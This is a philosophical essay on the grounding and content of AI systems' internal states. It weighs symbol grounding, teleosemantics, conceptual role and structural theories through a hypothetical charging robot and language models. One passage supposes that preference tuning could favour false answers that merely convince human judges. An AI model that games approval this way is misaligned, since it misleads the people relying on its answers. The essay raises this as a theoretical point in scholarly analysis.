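Steels declared the problem solved because the robots had created the categories, connected them to the world through their own cameras and agreed on the words, with no programmer or teacher supplying any of these. He argued that if the robots had failed to do this, they would have succeeded only by chance.

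The colour game falls short of Harnad's standard. A robot that knows the word "wabado" can use it to pick out pale blue samples, but it can't say that pale blue is lighter than navy, or learn a new colour from a description. In Harnad's terms, the vocabulary is still an inert taxonomy. Cangelosi identified the same gap in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, where he judged that the step from words tied to things to words tied to other words needs the most research. Steels did report further experiments in which robots developed words for spatial relations and ways of marking whose point of view they were using, so his claim rests on more than colour names. But in 2008 he had shown only that machines can originate labels, which is less than Harnad had asked for.

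### How much a designer may build in

Müller objects that someone had decided what would count as success in Steels's game, and he asks who a round was a success for. The robots strengthened a link after a successful round because the programmers had set them up to do so.

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had proposed a strict rule against this kind of help, called the zero semantic commitment condition. In the version Müller quotes from a later book by Floridi, the condition has three clauses. The designer may not presuppose any meaning inside the agent from the start. Nobody who already has meaningful language may put meaning into the agent from outside. The agent may, however, have its own capacities and resources. The condition is meant to prevent a theory of how meaning begins from assuming that some meaning is already there.

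Floridi applies the condition strictly. He rejects systems built to treat certain data as worth attending to or maintaining, and systems in which a competent language user tells the agent when it has succeeded. In his own proposal, an agent's internal states accompany its actions, such as following a wall, and each state serves as a first, primitive meaning for the symbol the agent associates with it. The purpose of the action does not help produce this meaning. Floridi says the agent therefore satisfies the condition, and that it differs from a sunflower turning towards the sun, which involves no meaning.

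Müller thinks the condition is too strong for anything to satisfy, including Floridi's own agent. An agent that uses a symbol must be able to use it wrongly, and he argues that nothing can be wrong for an agent that isn't trying to do anything. If the wall-follower has a goal, it breaks the condition as Floridi applies it. If it has no goal, it is like the sunflower, and there is no reason to call its states meanings.

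The objection is convincing because something can have goals without having meanings. Müller notes that plants have goals but no semantics. A designer could therefore build in a need for electricity without building in the concept of a charger. If the condition banned only ready-made meanings and not ready-made goals, Steels's robots would come much closer to passing. Children would do badly under the original condition, since they are born with needs and learn to talk from people who already can. Taddeo and Floridi could reply that they want to explain how meaning first arises, not how it passes from parent to child. But meaning presumably took many generations to evolve, and it did so in animals that were already trying to find food and shelter.

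### Whether the interaction has to be bodily

Steels thinks grounding clearly requires a body. At the workshop where he presented his results, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro remarked that people could play the colour game sitting around a table, which hardly seemed to require a body in the sense others had in mind. Steels answered that the players would still need to see and point. He added that having a body in one place creates the problem of perspective, so languages need ways to distinguish "my left" from "your left". But his agents did not each need their own body, and his team often had several take turns in the same one by loading an agent's complete state before a game and removing it afterwards.

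Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent needs no physical body at all. By embodiment they mean spatial presence in the physical world. By grounding they mean a mechanism that gives symbols consistent values based on things outside the symbols. They define intelligence as the possession of four properties and consider what each requires:

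- Prediction needs neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns.
- Motivation needs grounding, because symbols alone do not make one state of affairs better than another.
- Understanding causes needs interaction, because an agent has to see what its actions change. The environment must behave consistently, but it can be digital.
- Learning from experience needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad and a way to improve. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both without a body.

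They imagine a language model on a server that can browse the internet, edit files and write its own tools. A cooperative human sets it the goal of earning a certain sum in a fixed time. The human will transfer money or pass bot checks when asked, but contributes no ideas. The agent sells small pieces of software, compares what each method earns and does more of what works. Language-model agents already do many of these things.

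This is a good argument that some interaction does not require a body. The agent can learn from its mistakes when its code fails to run or a payment fails to arrive, much as an animal that has mistaken a mule for a horse can learn from the consequences. If Harnad's method can give "horse" its meaning, it is hard to see why it could not do the same for "file" or "payment".

The argument is weaker for words about physical things. Ma and Narayanan allow that an agent may need a body to acquire physical intuition, but they argue that intelligence does not require it. Yet someone who asks whether the agent understands "heavy" is asking about physical intuition. The agent could try to define "heavy" using words it had grounded online, but the dictionary studies suggest that this would be difficult. Its starting vocabulary would have to include a word from every circle of definitions, and words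 for files and payments would probably miss many of them. The need for a body may therefore vary with the subject matter, and Harnad's case is stronger for "bread" than for "spreadsheet".

### Why C is not yet a word

In Harnad's terms, C is a categorical representation if the robot learned it by trying to dock and getting feedback. It picks out chargers, and the printed word "charger" is a name attached to it. But C and the name don't yet mean *charger*, because the robot can't use the name in statements, so it doesn't understand the word. This would begin to change if the robot also had grounded words for "broken" and "door", and could learn from another robot that the charger by the door was broken and go to a different one. A robot that could do this across a wide range of cases would have the meaning Harnad's account requires, although it would still be far from passing T3.

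Steels would say that whose meaning C has depends on where C came from. If engineers trained it on photographs they had labelled, the meaning is theirs. It belongs to the robot if the robot drew the distinction itself because it needed power, and then settled on "XQ7" with the other robots. Floridi would object that the need for power was built in. Müller would answer that without a goal of this kind, driving to a forklift with a blue lamp would not be a mistake.

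The forklift is also a problem for Harnad. A filter separates a category only from things the robot might confuse with it. Feedback can make C more selective after the robot drives up to a blue lamp and receives no power. Until then, everything the robot has sensed and done fits *blue light* as well as it fits *charger*. The difference is that C kept steering the robot because the trips ended with a full battery, which a blue light alone would not have provided. Harnad mentions the history of an agent's dealings with things, but he does not explain how past success could make a state be about one thing rather than another.

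## The view that content comes from a history of selection

C has kept steering the robot for months because the trips ended with a full battery. Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a history like this can settle what a state is about. Its supporters hold that a state's content depends on its function, in the sense that pumping blood is the heart's function. Most of them think a thing's function is whatever it did in the past that explains why it is there now.

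### Why information is not enough

Teleosemantic theories usually start from information, which exists whether or not anyone notices it. Smoke carries information about fire. Shea defines the idea with probabilities. A state S carries information about a condition G if the probability of G given S differs from the probability of G alone:

P(G | S) ≠ P(G)

A system can exploit such a link only if it holds for a single underlying reason, so that lessons from old cases apply to new ones. Shea imagines a shade of green that marks harmful bacteria on meat and also happens to mark a poison in leaves. Someone who fell ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would be safe only by luck.

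Suppose that one in ten of the robot's camera images shows a dock, but nine in ten of the images that switch C on show one. C then carries information about docks. But almost all the images that switch C on show a blue light, so if C's content were whatever it correlates with most strongly, C would mean *blue light*.

Equating content with information also leaves no room for error. Suppose a frog shoots out its tongue when a fly goes past, and a state in its visual system means whatever causes it. If a bee then causes the state, the frog seems to have mistaken a bee for a fly. But bees are now among the causes, so the state means *fly or bee* and the frog was right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, on a crude causal theory every possible error stops counting as an error as soon as it happens. Jerry Fodor called this the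 disjunction problem.

### Functions and mistakes

Functions leave room for error, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A damaged heart that no longer pumps blood still has the function of pumping it, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, and this is why animals still have hearts. Most supporters of teleosemantics think that learning, like natural selection, can give things functions, since it keeps some of an animal's responses and eliminates others according to their results.

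In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state means what it has the function of indicating. If the frog's state has the function of indicating flies, it fails to perform that function when a bee sets it off, and this failure is misrepresentation.

Dretske used marine bacteria that avoid oxygen to illustrate a difficulty. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lure them upwards to their deaths. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud. But their function may only be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and they did that correctly. C raises the same difficulty, with the charger in place of the mud and the blue light in place of the magnetic field.

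Dretske answered that the creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If the robot could also learn to find docks by their hum or by a line on the floor, and then by other signs without limit, C could not be about any fixed list of signs. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. The condition also seems to deny content to perceptual states that an animal has without learning, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

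### How the system uses the state

Ruth Millikan put more weight on what happens after a state switches on. In her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means that there is danger here and now. More generally, a representation's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why such consumers still exist. The condition need not have held most of the time, as long as it held often enough for the response to be beneficial overall.

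In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that moves the tongue, and its job is to get food. Images on the retina and light reflected from flies have never provided that food, so the state means *frog food here*. It is wrong if an inedible bee triggers it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories like these for their account of artificial systems. A state S represents X if it meets three conditions:

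1. S carries information about X, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. The system uses S to guide what it does, and uses it because S carries that information.
3. S has the function of carrying the information, because evolution, learning or training favoured it for doing so.

In their 2026 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière state only two conditions, one about information and one about selection. Use is still part of the account, since carrying information can't help a system that never uses it.

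Shea's theory requires something more. The system must bring about its result robustly, which means from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. He illustrates this with a machine that drives along a line to a power source. One internal register, r, tracks its position and another, t, holds the target. The machine calculates the difference:

δ = t − r

The difference, δ, sets the speed of the wheels, and the machine stops when δ reaches zero. Suppose the power source is at 10 metres and t is 10. At 4 metres, r is 4 and δ is 6, so the machine drives on. If a fault makes r read 3 too high, the machine stops at 7 metres and gets no power. Shea would say that it failed because r misrepresented its position. This counts as a failure, and not just as stopping somewhere else, because the machine kept going in the past by reaching the power source. In another version, t changes at random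 until the machine happens to recharge, and then stays fixed. Learning has then given the machine the function of reaching that spot.

### Swampman

If content depends on a history of selection, something without that history has no content. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a chance event in a swamp produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, called Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy. But no part of him has been through evolution or learning, so on standard teleosemantic theories his brain states have no functions and he isn't thinking about anything. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe.

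Millikan and others reply that the intuition is mistaken. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, but such water is impossible, because water is H₂O. These philosophers think that a state with content likewise turns out to be a state with a certain kind of history.

Shea argues that history matters by imagining two monkeys that come into existence by chance. One reaches for grapes, while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, he argues, nothing makes one monkey's reaching correct and the other's incorrect. But the first monkey's reaching soon feeds it, and learning reinforces the habit, so a missed grape then counts as a failure. Shea accepts that a swamp creature has no contents at first, but on his view it begins to acquire them as soon as it interacts with the world. A theory that relied only on evolution would deny it any content even after a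 long life.

This is a good answer for the control of an arm but a less satisfying one for conscious experience. If Swampman has a sensation of red the moment he comes into existence, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that state is already about something. A supporter of teleosemantics has to deny either that he has the sensation or that having it is enough for content.

An artificial version of the case would be an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the untrained model's states mean nothing, although even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this. An engineer who compared the two networks would find no difference, so she would need the training records to know whether either one's states meant anything. Ordinary copying does not raise the same problem, because it is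 closer to inheritance than to a lightning strike. If a company copies the robot's trained network into a hundred new robots, each has its state C because C worked in the first robot.

### Flies, food and small dark things

Teleosemantics allows for mistakes, but its supporters disagree about which responses are mistakes. Karen Neander argued that the frog's state means *something small, dark and moving*. Selection can favour a visual system only for sensitivities it has, and the frog's has never been sensitive to nutrition. On her account, responding to a small dark bee is not an error, because the state correctly registers a small, dark, moving thing. The state would misrepresent if brain damage made the frog snap at an experimenter's hand.

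An imaginary species called the kimu makes Neander's view attractive. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a state that switches on when they see red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The climb keeps them away from the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's account, the state means that there are no predators here. Yet a kimu would walk into a crowd of predators if someone planted a red flag among them, and it might not recognise a predator in front of it. Millikan accepts this result. She distinguishes what a state represents from the properties that cause it, and asks how else an animal could represent something as food when nutrition is invisible.

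Others have proposed *small, dark, moving frog food*, or simply *fly*, since flies are the natural kind that explains why these properties go together. Some say that such a simple animal's state has no more precise content, and that this is not a problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries about exact content as misguided if the theory is meant to explain behaviour. This is reasonable for explaining how frogs catch flies, but less satisfying for explaining error, because the bee counts as a mistake on some of these accounts and not on others.

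There is more agreement that the frog's state is not about the image on its retina. Neander argued that selection favoured the frog's response to that image as a means of responding to the thing in front of it, not the other way round. The state is therefore about the thing in front of the frog. This answers Dretske's worry when the nearer signal is a step in a causal chain that starts with the more distant thing.

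### Language models trained on text

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the states of a language model trained only on text can carry information about docks, even though the model has never been near one, because what people write depends partly on how the world is. Even word order can reflect the world, since people tend to recount events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in this chain of testimony.

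As Williams points out, people often write about absent things, which limits what a model can learn from text. But text can be good evidence of lasting facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms. The comparison with uranium is less convincing, because a person who hears about uranium already has many other states with content and can use them to make sense of what she hears.

Selection is harder to establish. Pretraining rewards predictions that match the text, whether or not the text is true. If most texts say that the colour red enrages bulls, pretraining rewards the model for predicting "red", even though the cape's movement provokes them, not its colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière recognise this as the central issue and cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin on whether a model's history relates it to the right sorts of things.

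Their main reply is about preference tuning. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from any ultimate functions that prediction serves. Suppose that judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then favours internal states that help the model answer accurately. If a state helps because it carries information about Paris, it acquires the function of carrying that information, and whether it succeeds depends on what Paris is like. The model can still make things up, but its states then misrepresent the world, which requires them to have content.

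The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure that does not explain why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content has little to do with how impressive a system is. Simple animals have states with content, and a complicated system might have none. This reply seems right.

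Human judgement is a harder case for the argument, because judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate. Shea says that when a child learns to clap because her parent smiles when she does, her clapping has the function of making the parent smile. By the same reasoning, preference tuning would give a model's states the function of winning the judges' approval, and a false answer that convinced the judges would fulfil that function. Approval is then like the blue light and accuracy like the power supply. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges approve of an answer because it is accurate, so approval is only a means of selecting for accuracy. That is plausible when the judges run the code or look up the facts, but much less so when they go by how the answer sounds. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit the claim to subjects where preference tuning has emphasised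 accuracy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. Because there are many more descriptions than situations, a network with limited capacity can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. A list of legal moves cannot misdescribe the board as texts misdescribe bulls, so the state that best predicts the next move also tracks the board correctly. Butlin's doubt therefore has little force for games but remains serious for ordinary text, and they claim that pretraining alone may be enough only in limited domains.

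### Bodies and extra senses

If text and feedback can be enough, a system needs neither a body nor senses for its states to be about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body and senses are not sufficient either. One of their examples is CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. They doubt that its states are about things in the world, because matching is the only standard of success in its training. This is difficult to reconcile with what they say about pretraining. If tracking situations is an efficient way to predict text, tracking dogs should be an efficient way to match pictures of dogs with captions about them.

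SayCan is a better example. Its language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a robot carries them out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. Putting the model in charge of a robot therefore gives the model's states no new functions. A critic who thinks that preference tuning rewards only approval can still accept this conclusion. SayCan meets Harnad's requirement that a system be able to act on things, but on the selection account even that isn't enough if the results never shape the model's states.

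In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière said that the most interesting cases were now robot models such as Gemini Robotics and the π series. Training can favour a state in such a model because the state helps a gripper close on a cup, and whether the gripper succeeds doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. However, if a robot only learns to copy recorded arm movements, training rewards it for matching the recording, much as pretraining rewards a language model for matching text. The argument for content is stronger when the results of the robot's own attempts determine which states persist.

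The post also raised the possibility that different parts of an agent get their contents in different ways. A warehouse agent might combine a language model tuned on people's ratings, a controller trained by docking, and a written memory. A state in the language model could be about chargers because of what people have written, while C was about them because of what happened to the battery. If so, there might be no single answer to what the agent as a whole represents.

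Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the idea that the contents of artificial systems may not match human concepts. Training favours whatever distinctions help with prediction, reward or control, and these need not be the ones people make. For example, a docking robot might have a state that represents low, bright things it can reach without turning, a category for which English has no word. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether theories developed for animals are right for artificial networks. They say a good theory must still separate content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles of content and help predict the effects of changing them.

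### Simple controllers

If useful information and the right history are enough for content, very simple devices may have states with content. A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, raised this objection using PID controllers, which keep a quantity such as a car's speed close to a target. A PID controller calculates its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Its internal states are also there because they guide successful behaviour. Kryszak asked what distinguishes it from a language model, since people tune both and judge whether they succeed.

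One difference is that an engineer usually designs the controller. Shea accepts that design gives a device functions, but he does not count these as a source of original content because they depend on the designer's intentions. Learning from other people's reactions is different, as the clapping child shows. The objection still applies to a controller that adjusts its own settings based on the results. Shea's machine on the line is hardly more than a controller, and he is willing to say that its states represent things. He admits that the machine isn't very robust, so talk of content adds little to explaining its behaviour.

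Tyler Burge thinks such generosity is a mistake. He argues that theorists should attribute representations to a system only when doing so explains something in a distinctively psychological way, and that doing so explains nothing about plants or bacteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some supporters of teleosemantics have responded by adding conditions. Peter Schulte's theory requires perceptual constancy, such as registering that an object stays the same size as its image grows. Butlin proposed that one process must generate the behaviour and a separate one must fit it to the circumstances.

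A supporter of this view can accept that simple controllers have content without saying that they understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about edges. But accepting that simple controllers have content also makes the conclusion about language models less remarkable. If a self-adjusting thermostat can have a state that is about the temperature, then finding a state about Paris in a language model is little evidence that the model understands geography.

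### Charger or blue light?

C carries information about docks, the steering system uses it, and it has persisted because it led the robot to power. If the robot learned C from the results of its own attempts to dock, C has original content. If an engineer wrote C by hand, its function comes from her design. Months of successful docking might then give C a function of its own. Shea's formal definition, however, allows this kind of survival to create functions only in organisms, even though the machine on the line in his own example seems to acquire one that way.

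On Millikan's account, C means something like *power here*, because the trips helped the robot only when it found power. C therefore misrepresents when the lamp on the forklift or a dock with a cut cable triggers it. Shea's account supports a similar reading, since C's correlation with blue lights explains how the robot recharges only because the lights are on docks.

Neander's account rules out *a certain pattern on the camera* as the meaning of C, because the robot responds to the pattern as a means of responding to something in front of it. C seems to mean *blue light*, since the camera is sensitive to the light but not to the electricity. But this might depend on the wiring. If the charging current also powers the lamp, the light is a step in a causal chain that starts with the power, and the robot responds to the light as a means of responding to a live dock. If the lamp has its own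 battery, there is no such chain.

The case that C represents chargers is stronger if the robot is still learning. If the docks stopped supplying power but kept their blue lights, the robot would gradually stop following C. If the docks kept working but the company changed the lights to green, the robot would benefit from learning the new colour. Still, C's content would be narrower than the meaning of the English word "charger", because nothing in the robot's history has connected C with phone chargers, which would be of no use to it.

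## The view that relations among internal states fix their content

On the selection account, C's content depends on docks and on trips that ended with a full battery. Other theories start from C's relations to the robot's other states. A person seems to grasp what a charger is because her thoughts about chargers, batteries and electricity are connected. Conceptual role semantics holds that a state's content depends on its causal and inferential links to other states, both those that lead to it and those it leads to. Structural theories hold that a set of states represents a set of things, as a map does, when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things.

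### Conceptual roles

In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, the philosopher Ned Block (1997) defines the meaning of a representation as its role in an agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. The role includes what the representation would do in circumstances that never arise. It excludes effects unrelated to thinking, such as what newsprint does to fish wrapped in it.

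Logical words are the clearest case. Anyone who accepts A and accepts B may infer "A and B", and anyone who accepts "A and B" may infer either one. A state that combined other states in exactly this way would mean *and*, whatever it was made of. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that the theory fits such words most naturally because they do not refer to anything in the world. Supporters extend the theory to other words with examples like the equation f = m·a. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them, and people can reason with it even if they have no idea what mass ultimately is.

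The extension has difficulty accounting for reference. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes and taps is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, supposes that he and his exact double on Twin Earth each find their trousers on fire beside a swimming pool. Both think that water puts out fires, and both jump in. Their thoughts play the same role, but Block's is about H₂O and his double's is about XYZ.

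Block concludes that meaning has two factors. The first, conceptual role, is entirely in the head and explains why both men jump. The second is the relation between their thoughts and the world, which determines what the thoughts are about and whether they are true. Role still contributes to reference, because it determines what a thought would refer to in each setting. A thought with the same role would refer to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The setting also helps determine reference, and Block leaves it to a separate theory, perhaps a causal one, to explain how.

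Gilbert Harman preferred a single-factor theory in which conceptual roles extend into the world, so that the concept of red depends partly on its involvement in seeing red objects. Block tests this "long-armed" version on an astronaut from Earth who lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home that he is surrounded by water. If the role of "water" includes whatever he is now perceiving, his message is true. Harman agreed with Putnam that it is false, so he tied the role to the substance the astronaut normally uses the word for. Block objects that such revisions gradually build a theory of reference into the roles, until Harman's view differs from his own only in wording. That objection seems right, and on either view, relations among internal states do not by themselves determine what "water" refers to.

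### Conceptual roles in language models

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use conceptual roles to answer the octopus argument. They object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could be one, such as a piece of clear glass or, among intelligent ants, a pheromone. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, it was immediately obvious that people could buy stamps with them.

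On this view, a language model that assigns a high probability to the claim that people put stamps on letters so that the post office will deliver them has acquired part of the meaning of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such conceptual roles from text because people's conceptual roles produced the text, just as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also cite a mathematical result showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one dimension over time. They conclude that one can find out what a model's states mean only by examining how the states relate to each other.

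The stamp example shows that people don't learn the word "stamp" by seeing every kind of stamp, but it doesn't show that relations are enough, because the word's role involves letters and payments. Piantadosi and Hill write that having the right relationships lets a thinker determine the reference, but this works only for someone who can already pick out letters and payments. Harnad's reader with the Chinese dictionary was stuck because she had no words whose referents she could already pick out. "Aphid-sized accordion" is not an exception, because aphids and accordions exist. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", including what coconuts look like. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a role, so they disagree with Bender and Koller mainly about whether the other aspects should be called meaning.

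Millière and Buckner raise a different problem. The roles in Block's theory connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and a language model has neither in any straightforward sense. They also find it unclear whether correlations learned by predicting tokens amount to inferences or merely simulate them, and the answer depends partly on whether inference requires norms. An agent with a camera and a gripper does have sensory inputs and behaviour, but it remains unclear whether it makes inferences.

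### Maps and structural correspondence

The philosopher Robert Cummins imagined a driverless car that cannot sense the track it drives on. A pin inside the car sits in a slit cut along a card. As the car rolls forward, its axle pulls the card past the pin, and wherever the slit bends right, the pin steers the wheels right. If the car starts in the correct place, it reaches the end without touching the sides, because the slit has the same shape as the track.

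Structural theorists generalise from cases like this. Williams describes a structural correspondence as a mapping from internal vehicles to external things that preserves a pattern of relations. Let V be a relation among the vehicles v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, and let H be a relation among things in the world. V corresponds to H if some function f assigns one of the things to each vehicle, leaves none of the things out, and satisfies this condition for every pair of vehicles:

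V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

V and H can be different kinds of relation. On a paper map both are spatial, but in a brain V might be the tendency of one cell to activate another.

Suppose the warehouse robot has three internal states, p, q and r, and its wiring links p with q and q with r. A loading bay, an aisle and a dock lie in a line, in that order. Linked states stand for neighbouring places if p stands for the bay, q for the aisle and r for the dock. The same is true if p stands for the dock and r for the bay. The links determine only what q stands for, because only the aisle has two neighbours.

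A one-way link removes the symmetry. Suppose that the robot can roll off the loading bay down a step but cannot climb back up, and that the link from p to q now runs in one direction only. The two relations are:

- V, the links inside the robot: from p to q, from q to r, and from r to q.
- H, the journeys the robot can make directly: from the bay to the aisle, from the aisle to the dock, and from the dock to the aisle.

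If p now stood for the dock and r for the bay, the link from q to r would correspond to a journey from the aisle to the bay, which the robot can't make. Only one assignment of states to the three places is left. With enough relations, every state might have a unique place in the pattern, so the pattern can seem to determine what each state is about.

But suppose the company owns a second warehouse with the same plan, which the robot has never visited. The map fits that warehouse just as well. Adding distances and the height of every shelf would not help if the second warehouse shared them. The map can even fit something that is not a building. A new printer can go from sealed in its box to idle but never back, and it can switch back and forth between idle and printing. These three states have the same pattern as the three places.

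Mistakes are also hard to explain by structure alone. If the robot's map contains a link where the warehouse has a wall, the map perfectly matches some other possible building. Its structure doesn't explain why it is a bad map of the warehouse rather than a good map of the other building. Cummins answered that error is a mismatch between what a representation depicts and the target to which a system applies it. This explains the mistake, but something besides the structure must then determine the target.

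### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutations

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about that world, because any collection with enough members can have any structure.

To see why, take a brick, the Moon and a spoon, and let p stand for the brick, q for the Moon and r for the spoon. Now let H be the relation that holds from the brick to the Moon, from the Moon to the spoon and from the spoon to the Moon, and nowhere else. This relation has no name and nobody would ever need it, but in logic any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. The robot's map corresponds to H perfectly. The same recipe works for any pattern and any things, provided that f gives each vehicle a different thing:

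H = the set of all pairs (f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) for which V(vᵢ, vⱼ) holds

The claim that some relation among certain things has the same pattern as a set of internal states implies only that there are enough of those things. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* that this applies to language models. Whatever word vectors a model has, given enough things, some relation among them will match the pattern of which vectors are close together.

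Putnam's permutation argument starts from the opposite end, with words that already have their correct interpretation, and scrambles it. Suppose that "dock" refers to the robot's dock. Pair the dock with the kettle in the staff kitchen, and let everything else be its own partner. Now reinterpret "dock" so that it refers to the kettle, and reinterpret "has power" so that it is true of a thing exactly when the thing's partner has power. "The dock has power" is still true in exactly the same circumstances, because the kettle's partner is the dock. More generally, for any one-to-one pairing π, reinterpret each name to refer to the partner of its old referent and each predicate F as a new predicate F′, so that:

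F′(π(x)) if and only if F(x)

Relations between several things work the same way. True sentences stay true, and valid inferences stay valid. So even a complete set of true sentences, with all the inferences among them, would not settle whether "dock" refers to the dock or the kettle.

Someone might add that "dock" refers to docks because docks cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this is just another sentence, and that one can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else. His critics reply that the causal link itself fixes the reference, not a sentence about it. The critics seem to be right, but their reply doesn't help anyone who thinks relations among words or internal states are enough to fix content.

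Computation raises a similar difficulty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) shows that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if there are no limits on how the network's states map to the algorithm's steps. As one remedy, it considers using an independent theory of content to narrow down the possible algorithms. But a theorist who does this can't then use the algorithm to work out the content without arguing in a circle.

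### Which relations count

Newman's recipe depends on relations that exist only as lists of pairs, so an obvious reply is to exclude such relations. Li and colleagues defend their own work this way. They compared the nearest neighbours of words in language models with the same words' nearest neighbours in recordings of brain activity. They chose the relation in advance and used the same one on both sides, so the match could have failed and is therefore not trivial.

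Excluding artificial relations rules out the brick, the Moon and the spoon, but not the second warehouse. It doesn't rule out the printer either, because being able to change directly from one state to another is an ordinary relation. The restriction also needs a justification. If a theorist allows only relations that seem natural to her, her own judgement seems to help determine what the robot's states are about.

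Most structural theorists therefore require exploitation. The details vary. Paweł Gładziejewski, for instance, asks that the correspondence guide action. Williams reports broad agreement that the system must use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task, and he separates two parts of this requirement:

- Processing inside the system must be sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. Neurons might differ slightly in hue, and their hues might mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to differences in hue.
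- Success must depend on how well the internal relation matches the external one. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

The standard example is the place cells in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain. Each place cell fires mainly when the rat is in one particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate each other, so the pattern of activation mirrors the distances between the spots, even though the cells are not arranged in the brain as the spots are on the ground.

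The cells can also fire in sequence while the rat is not moving, and some of these sequences match a route it is about to take. According to several models of how rats plan, the brain runs through possible sequences from the rat's present location to a place where it has found food, and the rat takes the route with the shortest sequence. If these models are right, both parts of the requirement hold. The planning process responds to the links between cells, and the rat finds a short route because strongly linked cells stand for places that are close together. If someone scrambled the links, each cell would still fire in its usual spot, but the rat would choose bad routes.

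Exploitation also rules out the second warehouse as what the map represents, because the map has helped the robot reach the dock in this building, and the other building's layout has made no difference to whether it arrived. The same reasoning applies to the printer. But on this account, relations alone do not fix the content. The rat's place cells are about particular spots largely because they respond to those spots, and feedback determines what counts as success, much as in Shea's version of teleosemantics.

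Structure may add to information in at least two ways. First, a state can get content from its place in the pattern. A new cell that had never responded to any spot could still stand for the place between two neighbouring spots if it were linked to the cells for both. Second, a correspondence can be useful even if it arose by luck. Suppose an engineer installs a randomly generated map that happens to fit the warehouse. The map carries no information about the building, since it would have been the same if the walls had been elsewhere, yet the robot could navigate by it. A theory that relies only on information would not explain why the map is useful.

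Some philosophers remain unconvinced. Artiga (2026) defines structural representation as the use of such a correspondence to accomplish a task, and argues that on any interpretation of this notion, it is unclear whether it can serve the theoretical purposes that others expect it to serve. Whether language models use the correspondences that researchers find in them is also an empirical question.

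### Holism

If a state's content depends on its relations to all other states, a change anywhere seems to change the content of every state. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this their main objection in the 1990s. Suppose Ann infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and Bob does not. The word then has a different role for each of them, and so do "zoo", "stripes" and every other word connected with tigers. They can't disagree about whether tigers are dangerous, because they mean different things by the question.

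Block's second factor helps here, since Ann and Bob can both refer to tigers however differently they reason about them. But he needs conceptual roles to explain behaviour, and no psychological law could cover them both if they never shared a role. One could count only the inferences that belong to a word's definition, such as the one from "tiger" to "animal", but many philosophers doubt that anyone can separate definitions from ordinary beliefs. Block adds that such inferences would not distinguish "cat" from "dog". He suggests asking how similar two meanings are, along several dimensions, instead of whether they are the same.

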